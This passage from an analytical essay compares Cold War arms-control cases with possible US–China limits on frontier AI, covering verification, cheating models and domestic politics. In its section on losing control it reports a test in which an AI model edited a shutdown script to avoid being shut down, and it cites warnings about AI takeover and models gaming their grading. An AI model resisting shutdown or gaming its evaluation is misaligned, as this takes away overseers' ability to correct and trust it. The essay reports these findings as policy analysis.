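| Low value | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Danger to the owner | Some | Yes | Little | Yes | Little | Little at first |
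| Safety against cheating | Yes | Yes, for the US | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only before testing ended |
| Weak supporters | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Congress | Yes | No | No |
| Early timing | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Until June 1970 |
| Favourable terms | Yes | No deal needed | Yes | No deal needed | No deal offered | No |
| Open fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the weapons given up had weak support. This reasoning can easily become circular, because the supporters of any abandoned weapon look weak afterwards, so the evidence has to come from before the decision. In two of the cases it does. The Senate split evenly over Safeguard almost three years before the ABM Treaty, and General Wheeler had given up most of the case for biological weapons a week before Nixon's announcement. The hydrogen bomb also had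 eminent opponents, including three of the five atomic energy commissioners, but they could only advise Truman, whereas senators who opposed Safeguard could vote against funding it.

In all four successes, both sides were also safe against cheating, though for different reasons. Satellites could detect the radars that a national missile defence needed, while a secret Soviet stock of germs did little to weaken American deterrence. This safety looks necessary, but it is not sufficient. Both governments could probably have detected a first hydrogen bomb test, yet the United States never offered a pledge.

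Restraint was easier when a weapon had little value and endangered its owner, but neither condition was essential. The rivals limited missile defence even though it had powerful believers and posed little danger to its owner. How early they considered restraint predicts very little about whether they achieved it. The United States gave up biological weapons after stockpiling them, and both rivals built the hydrogen bomb although neither had one when the debate began. Timing matters mainly for weapons such as MIRVs, where each side loses its last chance to see what the other has once the weapon is tested.

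Any voluntary agreement needs favourable terms, because a state that expects to lose can refuse to sign, but a state that acts alone does not need such terms. The rivals had other ways to compete in all six cases, so this cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Having other ways to compete may still be necessary for restraint, since none of these cases shows a great power giving up a weapon without them.

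Six cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions with any confidence, especially when several of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a weapon of low value usually has weak supporters, and cheating on a ban of that weapon usually matters less. A formal model helps by showing how some of the conditions depend on one another.

### How much cheating a deal can survive

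Coe and Vaynman begin with a puzzle. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree on whatever settlement an arms race would have produced and save the money. In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. The watching state offers more generous terms on whatever they dispute in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it catches the other cheating. Without inspections, such a deal can hold only if

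δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The symbols mean the following.

- δ (delta) is the weight each side gives the next period compared with the present one. At 0.9, a benefit next period counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the rival detects a period of secret work that has not yet produced the weapon.
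- S is the value of the deal, meaning what both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- G is the gain from arming, or how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than if its rival catches and punishes it.
- k is the cost of one period of secret work.

The right side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the cheater's expected loss. If the weapon works, the cheater loses the rewards of the deal, because under the model's assumptions everyone learns of the weapon at once. If the attempt fails, the cheater can still lose them, because the rival may notice the attempt.

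Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 1 and k is 0.05. If the gain from arming is 4, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05, or 0.31. The expected loss is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least about 27 per cent. Changing one or two of the numbers has a large effect on this threshold.

| Situation | Gain (G) | Chance that cheating succeeds (λ) | Value of the deal (S) | Detection needed per period |
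|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon of little value | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 | None |
| Starting example | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 27% |
| More valuable weapon | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 72% |
| Quicker cheating | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 68% |
| More valuable weapon and deal | 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 30% |

A cheater risks detection in every period until its weapon works. Even if the chance of detection is 27 per cent per period, a cheater that keeps trying has only about a 29 per cent chance of getting the weapon before its rival catches it. If the chance of detection is 72 per cent, its chance of success falls to about 13 per cent.

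In the model, an agreement to give up a weapon of little value tends to be safe against cheating because a cheater would gain little. Such an agreement can hold even if neither side can see inside the other's laboratories, which was roughly the American position on biological weapons. For a more valuable weapon, the two sides need either good surveillance or an agreement that saves them a lot.

The model makes two simplifications that matter for the Cold War cases. First, it assumes that a successful cheater's new weapon becomes known at once because the cheater wants to bargain with it. The Soviet Union instead hid its biological weapons for nearly two decades after the treaty took effect, so the model makes deals on easily hidden weapons look safer than they are. Second, it treats each state as a single decision-maker. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition to arms control is a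 serious problem only because adequate monitoring is usually too revealing. The hydrogen bomb fits that argument poorly, because a pledge against testing would have needed no inspectors and Truman's officials still never developed such a pledge. The model is therefore more useful for identifying when a deal could hold than for predicting whether a government will seek one.

### Inspections that reveal too much

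Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would discover cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so neither side would take a military risk by agreeing. In the numerical example, everything the two sides dispute is worth 10 over time, so the gain from arming is always less than 10, and a 94 per cent chance of detection would be enough for a deal on any weapon.

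In practice, inspectors checking compliance may also learn where an air base is vulnerable, how few shells an army has or where a leader sleeps. This transparency–security trade-off adds a second requirement to the model. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build better weapons. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, no deal can hold.

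The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard. In 1932 the British Admiralty told the cabinet that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and checking the size of their guns. It accepted that spies would miss small violations of the tonnage limits, but thought such violations unimportant.

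Limits on armies and air forces were much harder to check. A factory that built airliners could build bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to accept them at home. Its navy minister feared they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

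Iraq shows how this trade-off can lead to war. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, and thorough inspections could have confirmed it. But inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him from assassination. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. Iraq blocked the most sensitive visits, American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that a state may refuse inspectors even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state is cheating.

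The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of them travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either.

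In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed close inspection of a single missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that some cheating might escape this system, but judged that it would catch enough. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy. They had concluded that their military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting real strength.

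The INF Treaty shows that rivals can give up weapons they have already deployed, and that inspectors can verify limits when satellites are not enough. But verification improved and Soviet thinking changed in the same few years, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that this depends on two features of a technology, rather than on whether it is dual use, since almost all technologies are. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need more access to detect cheating, and when integration is high, the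 same access exposes more secrets.

They classified 24 weapons technologies by these features and compared the results with the history of attempts to limit them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Best prospects, such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Moderate prospects, such as warships and combat aircraft |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Moderate prospects, such as nuclear technology | Worst prospects, such as drones and cyber weapons |

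Nuclear technology shows why restraint is easier when a technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside to check. Many states have accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. When West Germany objected to the proposed inspections in 1967, its officials complained about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry and did not mention wider military risks.

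Space technology moved from the group best suited to arms control to the group least suited to it. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s both countries used satellites for many purposes, and observers could no longer easily tell a repair craft from a weapon. The superpowers held three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989 but failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

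Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, the strategic arms talks that produced the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Vaynman and Volpe argue that changes in the rockets made it possible. In 1962 American analysts reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The two explanations are probably compatible, since the silos made missiles easy to recognise and satellites let the United States count them.

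The theory explains less about the two main failures. Nobody would have mistaken a hydrogen bomb test for civilian activity. With MIRVs, it was hard to tell a missile with three warheads from a missile with one, and both were plainly military. Observers may therefore also need to tell permitted weapons from forbidden ones, which Vaynman and Volpe's definition of distinguishability does not cover.

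Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies with the worst prospects for arms control. For these technologies, they suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have, as the American pledge on anti-satellite tests does. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### Political openings and mixed motives

Technology changes slowly, so it rarely explains why rivals reach an agreement in one year and not the year before. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, published in February 2026, looks for part of the answer in domestic politics. The book counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. It argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest makes a rival less certain what the other side wants.

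Vaynman's claim that uncertainty about a rival can lead a government to seek an arms control agreement is surprising, because political scientists usually treat uncertainty as a cause of conflict. The effect depends on what the government believed beforehand. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate. If it comes to think the chance is closer to one half, a deal with strong inspections becomes worth trying, which Vaynman calls *risking*. A government that is nearly sure its rival will cooperate may rely on an informal understanding. If it begins to doubt its rival, it seeks a written agreement with light monitoring, which Vaynman calls *hedging*.

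The INF Treaty fits the first pattern. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere about cooperating. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Neither side trusted the other, but both had reason to think their old assessments might be out of date.

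The hydrogen bomb may have been a missed opportunity of the same kind, since Stalin died just too late for a ban on first tests. However, leaders and cabinets change so often that an analyst can find some political upheaval before almost any agreement. A few good examples therefore cannot establish that upheaval helps make agreements possible. Testing that theory requires a comparison with similar upheavals that produced no agreement.

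Uncertainty may lead governments to negotiate, but each still needs enough support at home to conclude a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage. People who disagree about these purposes can support the same treaty partly because they want results at different times. The ABM Treaty gave supporters of stability immediate limits on missile defenses, while supporters of advantage could wait for better technology and withdraw later. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament joined the coalition because they thought mutual vulnerability would permit deep cuts in offensive weapons.

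Rivals can also both expect an advantage from the same terms. The Washington naval treaty allowed the United States more battleships than Japan, but the United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home. Mixed motives make agreements easier to reach but also more fragile, as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty showed.

### The weapons nobody remembers

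All these theories draw mainly on well-known weapons and treaties, which may make restraint look rarer than it is. Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), argues that historians remember alarming new weapons and failed treaties but relegate weapons that were never built to footnotes. People who do hear of an abandoned weapon tend to assume it would never have worked.

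The essay's examples include radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10,000-megaton bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. According to the essay, states also considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some governments gave up because of cost or technical doubts, and others because of bureaucratic quarrels, treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks.

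Three features seem to have helped states stop on their own: a long development path with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. The American biological weapons programme fit this description well. The army ran it, the weapons had no civilian market, and hardly anyone outside the government defended them.

Maas's survey shows that the well-known treaties are an incomplete record of restraint, and that governments have stopped for reasons other than technical failure. Its 160 cases don't show how often restraint happens, because the survey has no matching count of the technologies that states did pursue. Maas calls them candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Some were not decisions, such as the thousands of years that weavers went without the flying shuttle, and others involved no rival. Some of the restraint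 may also be temporary. The list includes Brilliant Pebbles, the plan for missile interceptors in orbit, and the United States is now developing a similar system for Golden Dome.

### The objection that arms control works only where nobody needs it

The strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), thought such successes proved very little. In his view, rivals hostile enough to need limits on their weapons are too hostile to accept them, so the only rivals who agree to limits are those who no longer need them. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) summarises Gray's position as saying that arms control is "either impossible, or unimportant".

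Dodge also argues that democracies keep their agreements while authoritarian states break them when convenient, and that elected leaders who have taken credit for a treaty are slow to admit it is failing. Japan and Germany exceeded the naval limits between the wars and faced few consequences. In the 1990s, Dodge argues, the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads without persuading its adversaries to show similar restraint. Dodge recommends that every American negotiating team include a group of internal critics, and that Congress ask in advance what the government would do about violations.

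Much of the Cold War record supports the sceptics. Orbital bombs and biological weapons were of little use to countries with nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons until it collapsed. The point about enforcement also exposes a weakness in Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that a state punishes any cheating it detects. If a government acts on only half the violations it sees, a gain of 4 in the numerical example requires 54 per cent detection instead of 27, and even perfect detection would not be enough for a gain of 8.

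In the same example, if the gain from arming is below about 0.6, arming is not worth its cost and a deal is unimportant. If the gain is so large that no acceptable monitoring could deter cheating, a deal is impossible. A deal is both useful and possible between these two limits, so Gray's claim requires that hardly any real weapon fall there.

The ABM Treaty is the best test among the four cases, because powerful people wanted missile defences. It survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of Reagan's first term, and the United States left in 2002, when relations with Moscow were much better. On Gray's view, the treaty should have been hardest to keep when the two countries were most hostile. The sceptics have a better case about how the treaty began, because relations had improved by 1972 and the invasion of Czechoslovakia had earlier delayed the talks.

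The treaty also mattered because it restricted the tests that Reagan wanted for his defences in space. Dodge argues that it harmed the United States, but is mistaken in saying that it prohibited American research on missile defence. The Pentagon had insisted on leaving research open. Dodge is right that the number of Soviet warheads increased sharply after 1972, which counts against the expectation that limits on defences would stop the growth of offensive forces. But the number of American warheads increased sharply too, so the United States was not holding back alone.

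The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is harder to judge. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that this violation did not destroy the ABM Treaty or prevent the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed two years before Moscow admitted the breach. Dodge thinks such patience is exactly what is wrong with American arms control. It did little harm in this case because the radar was never finished, but it would be reckless with a weapon that could change the balance of power in a few weeks.

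Gray's rule is also difficult to disprove, because its defenders can call any successful agreement unimportant afterwards. A fair test has to be based on how important the weapon seemed before the agreement. By that standard missile defence was important, given the support it had in Washington in 1969. The ABM Treaty is therefore an exception to the claim that arms control between hostile rivals must fail, though one exception does not make such agreements likely.

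## Would frontier AI be as easy to give up?

Of the four Cold War cases, missile defence is the most like frontier AI, because powerful people wanted it and their governments limited it anyway. But in 1972 missile defence was unproven and had no civilian customers, whereas companies already sell frontier AI around the world. Whether the US and Chinese governments would want to limit AI depends on what they would lose, how much they fear it, and who at home would oppose limits.

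### What a state would lose

In 1969 the agents and delivery systems for American biological weapons cost $7 million a year, roughly $60 million in today's money. Limits on frontier AI would cost far more. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American chip export controls, puts their cost to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, even though they mainly target one country.

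AI is also useful to scientists and soldiers. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon notes that machine learning has already brought great advances on problems such as how proteins fold, which can lead quickly to new drugs and vaccines. The two military uses he singles out are finding targets faster and more accurately, and breaking into the networks that enemy forces depend on. He compares the likely benefit to that of drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow the Russian advance.

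The United States could give up biological weapons partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable substitute for frontier AI.

The loss would be smaller if a limit covered only systems that nobody has built yet. AI Frontiers argues that superintelligence is not yet part of either country's economy, so forgoing it would not disrupt existing businesses or armed forces. Like the ban on orbital bombs, such a limit would come before deployment. However, nobody had borrowed or spent heavily in the expectation of orbital bombs. Investors in data-centre ventures such as Stargate already have a stake in systems that don't exist yet, because those ventures would be hard to justify if models stopped improving.

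### The dispute over decisive advantage

Donald Trump summed up the case for racing on 14 September 2026, when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). The fuller argument is that the leading country will use its AI to build better AI, so its lead will grow, and that it will eventually have a system that can design new weapons and disable a rival's nuclear forces. AI Frontiers quotes Dario Amodei's phrase for the result, an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies permanently keep the dominance they had when the Soviet Union fell.

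One objection is that rivals catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its security. Ord expects that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security, leaving rival teams close behind. The United States was also the only nuclear power for four years and could not dominate the Soviet Union in that time. The objection is weaker if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months might then matter as much as a lead of several years did before.

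Fearon makes a different objection, that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and could not rehearse the attack. If the strike had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent.

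The rival would also respond. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, build decoys and choose its routes of attack at random. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. Fearon notes that smugglers already move huge quantities of drugs across borders, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields there.

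He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy but is still very dangerous to invade. A country made much richer by AI would face the same problem with any rival whose nuclear forces could survive an attack.

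Fearon's third point is that adoption takes time. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories build it and an army learns to use it, and each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would bring sudden superiority in tanks or aircraft, but a weaker reason to doubt it in cyberwarfare, where software can be used almost as soon as it works. Fearon accepts that if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable its rival's communications, its conventional forces could gain a great deal in the short run. He also expects that better AI could weaken existing nuclear forces, and that the time before their owners adapted could be dangerous.

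Given these objections, permanent domination is unlikely while rivals keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack. A large temporary advantage is still possible, perhaps enough to decide a war over Taiwan, and leaders could still believe that AI offers more than that.

### Why a larger prize cuts both ways

If rivals believe frontier AI would give them a decisive advantage, they are more tempted to cheat on an agreement, but the agreement is also more valuable to them. In the numerical version of Coe and Vaynman's model, doubling the gain from arming greatly raised the level of detection a deal needed, but also doubling the value of the deal cancelled most of that increase.

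AI Frontiers emphasises the value of a deal, arguing that the assumption behind the race, that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, also makes the race self-defeating. A country close to that advantage would first have to avoid a pre-emptive attack by nuclear-armed rivals. It would then have to keep control of a hastily built system more powerful than any army. Finally, it would have to stop the few people in charge of that system from overpowering Congress, the courts and the armed forces.

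An essay from the Lowy Institute starts from the same assumption and reaches a bleaker conclusion, that each side would race even if it thought the technology unsafe, because only the winner would get the prize while everyone would share the risk of extinction. The essay calls this situation the "suicide region".

A simple calculation shows when that conclusion holds. Let *W* be what a state gains by winning alone, *D* what it loses in a catastrophe, and *c* the chance that racing causes one, and let mutual restraint be worth 0. If the rival holds back, racing is worth (1 − *c*)*W* − *cD*. Restraint is better when this value is negative, which happens when *c* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*).

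| Value of winning (*W*) | Loss in a catastrophe (*D*) | Restraint is better if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

A larger prize therefore makes a leader willing to accept more danger. But a leader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent will race even for a prize slightly larger than 1, so leaders' beliefs about the danger can matter as much as the size of the prize.

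The Lowy essay's argument is stronger when the rival is already racing. A country that holds back then still faces much of the danger and lets its rival take the advantage, so holding back makes sense only if a second racer would make a catastrophe much more likely. Fear of the technology can support an agreement between two countries, but it gives either one much less reason to stop alone. Nixon could give up germ weapons alone because a Soviet germ weapon would not have given Moscow much of an advantage.

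### Losing control of the technology

Nixon objected to biological weapons partly because their consequences might be uncontrollable. A disease could spread beyond its target and back to the country that released it. With AI, the fear is that a system will pursue aims its developers did not intend and that they will be unable to stop it.

Small failures of control have already appeared in tests. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a May 2025 test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Its staff told several advanced models to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disobeyed in seven of 100 runs by editing the script that would have shut it down. Without the instruction, it sabotaged the script in 79 of 100. This evidence is limited because the scenario was contrived and, as Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge,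 an AI model largely wrote this part of their article.

AI Frontiers explains that the problem could grow because a superintelligence would act on its own, whereas a nuclear weapon needs human operators. Even a goal that seems harmless could end in catastrophe if the system misunderstood what its makers wanted, and small misunderstandings would matter more as its abilities grew. A race would make such a catastrophe harder to prevent, because methods that controlled weaker models might fail on stronger ones before anyone had developed replacements.

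Some prominent researchers think time is short. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports both warnings.

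Others expect the danger to stay manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can control it with familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may access. The Palisade test partly supports this view, since a plain instruction cut the failures from 79 in 100 to seven. But that would still be far too many for a system that could do serious harm.

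The argument that frontier AI endangers its owner is therefore serious, though less settled than it was for biological weapons. In 1969 even the general who defended those weapons accepted most of their drawbacks. AI experts still disagree about whether the worst outcome is likely, and no one can test that safely.

### What Trump and Xi say they believe

A shared danger encourages restraint only if both leaders believe in it. Trump has dismissed the danger more than once. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, states that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that he called safety fears a hoax. He also said regulation could bankrupt AI companies. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he still denied downplaying the risk.

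Xi Jinping sounds more worried. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, according to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

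Xi's words are weak evidence that he would accept a limit. In the Shanghai speech he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026), which fits China's long-standing complaint about American controls on chip exports. When Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering". A government can sincerely want human control of AI and still refuse to slow down, just as Trump can agree to talks on AI's risks while calling the worst of them a hoax.

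The two governments may agree more easily about misuse, because it is much easier for rivals to agree that terrorists should not have a technology than to give up some of it themselves. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, cites a Chinese account of the summit in which Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Fearon thinks that the greatest danger from advanced AI is that it will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and that Washington and Beijing could have a common interest in stopping them. The superpowers had a similar interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which kept nuclear weapons from other countries without requiring either superpower to disarm quickly.

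### Companies, investors and voters

The army's Chemical Corps, which ran the American biological weapons programme, had few supporters by 1969, but frontier AI's supporters include some of the world's richest companies, their investors, and officials who see it as the centre of the contest with China.

Yet some of the people who build it are asking for limits. Scribner reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed in September that AI was becoming more powerful very quickly, perhaps beyond what people can understand and monitor. In 1969 the president gave up a weapon and its makers had to accept his decision, but in 2026 the president has refused several AI makers' calls for a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Altman and Amodei could control the pace themselves without a regulatory framework.

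Sacks has a point about sincerity, since a company is free to slow its own work. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't, and rival states face the same problem. Company leaders also change their minds. The Cairo Review notes that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he strongly advocated winning that race, and in 2026 he called for a slower one.

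American voters are more consistently worried. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities in both parties, said so in an October poll, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Schwartz cites a Gallup poll from March in which nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area.

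Missile defence lost support in a similar way, when residents of large cities objected to nuclear-armed interceptors nearby and senators became reluctant to pay for them. But the government was the only buyer of interceptors, so Congress could limit them by withholding money. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so Congress would have to pass a law to slow them down, and Trump could veto it.

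A president who wanted to restrain the companies would find it easier. Trump has said his government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, and Scribner reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. Public opinion could therefore support a future agreement, but it has not yet overcome a president who opposes one.

### Whether China would use restraint to catch up

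Even an American president who feared AI might refuse a limit, believing that China would gain from it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it benefits whenever the United States slows down. They recommend that the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the technology.

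The Soviet biological programme is reason to take the concern about cheating seriously, and whether that concern can be met depends largely on how well each country could monitor the other. Whether China could catch up depends on the kind of limit. The American lead would remain if both sides froze their work where it stood, but if both accepted the same ceiling, China could rise to it without cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union had this dispute over multiple warheads in 1970, when each proposed a ban that suited its own position and they agreed to neither.

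It would be hard to persuade China to accept a freeze, which would preserve the American lead. Hatz reports one scholar's view that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China would find a common ceiling easier to accept. The United States accepted equal limits on missile defences in 1972, even though its leaders thought they had better technology. A ceiling on AI makes sense for the United States if the danger of building systems above it outweighs the value of staying ahead.

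China's behaviour in 2026 also fits poorly with the claim that it is eager for arms control on AI. If Beijing had expected to profit from an American slowdown, it could easily have encouraged one in September, but its Foreign Ministry criticised the idea. Beijing may distrust any proposal that comes with American chip controls, as Amodei's did. Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that China would join only if it expected to benefit, but the same was true of both parties to the ABM Treaty, which lasted 30 years.

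Denying China the technology also carries risks. The Cairo Review argues that controls have pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that the belief in a decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling. If Beijing thought American companies were close to such an advantage with the help of chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Nobody can check this judgement about Chinese leaders in advance, but it follows from the same premise that makes some Americans want to race.

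### Which motives carry over

Critics of nuclear analogies doubt that any of these precedents should guide AI policy. They point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers and how fast it will advance. Hatz replies that comparing very different things can still be useful because it provides concepts, shows which policies would fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her sample of works probably favours that answer, since she included only those that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

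The critics are right about AI's value, because the differences that make it hard to compare with a bomb also mean that a country would lose much more by giving it up. They are less persuasive about its danger, since a leader who feared losing control of AI would have a reason for restraint even if it were nothing like a bomb.

| Motive for restraint | Biological weapons, 1969 | Today's frontier AI | Much more capable AI |
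|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | Yes | No | No, though nobody depends on it yet |
| Danger to the owner | Yes | Some | Possibly extreme, but disputed |
| Weak supporters | Yes | No | No, though some developers want a slower pace |
| Favourable terms | No deal needed | Unlikely | Possible if both leaders fear it |
| Other ways to compete | Yes | Few | Yes, with today's AI |

The case for giving up today's frontier AI is weak in almost every row of the table. The case for a narrow limit on future systems is stronger, because companies could keep selling their products and the two countries could keep competing in chips, applications and robots. Such a limit might forbid removing human oversight from AI systems that carry out high-risk research, an example Miles Brundage gives in the RAND collection. Developers have their own reasons to avoid that step, since they would be the first to lose control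 of the results. But people who believe AI could give one country a decisive advantage expect it to come from AI that improves itself with little human help, so both countries may be most tempted to break the rule that best protects them.

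## Could the United States and China check a limit on frontier AI?

Putting a warhead in orbit or destroying a satellite is a distinct act, and a government knows whether it has done it. No act in frontier AI is as easy to define, so negotiators would have to choose what to forbid. Their choice would largely determine whether the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

### What a limit would forbid

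The easiest limit to define is a ceiling on training, the stage in which developers set a model's parameters by running huge amounts of data through it. Engineers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷.

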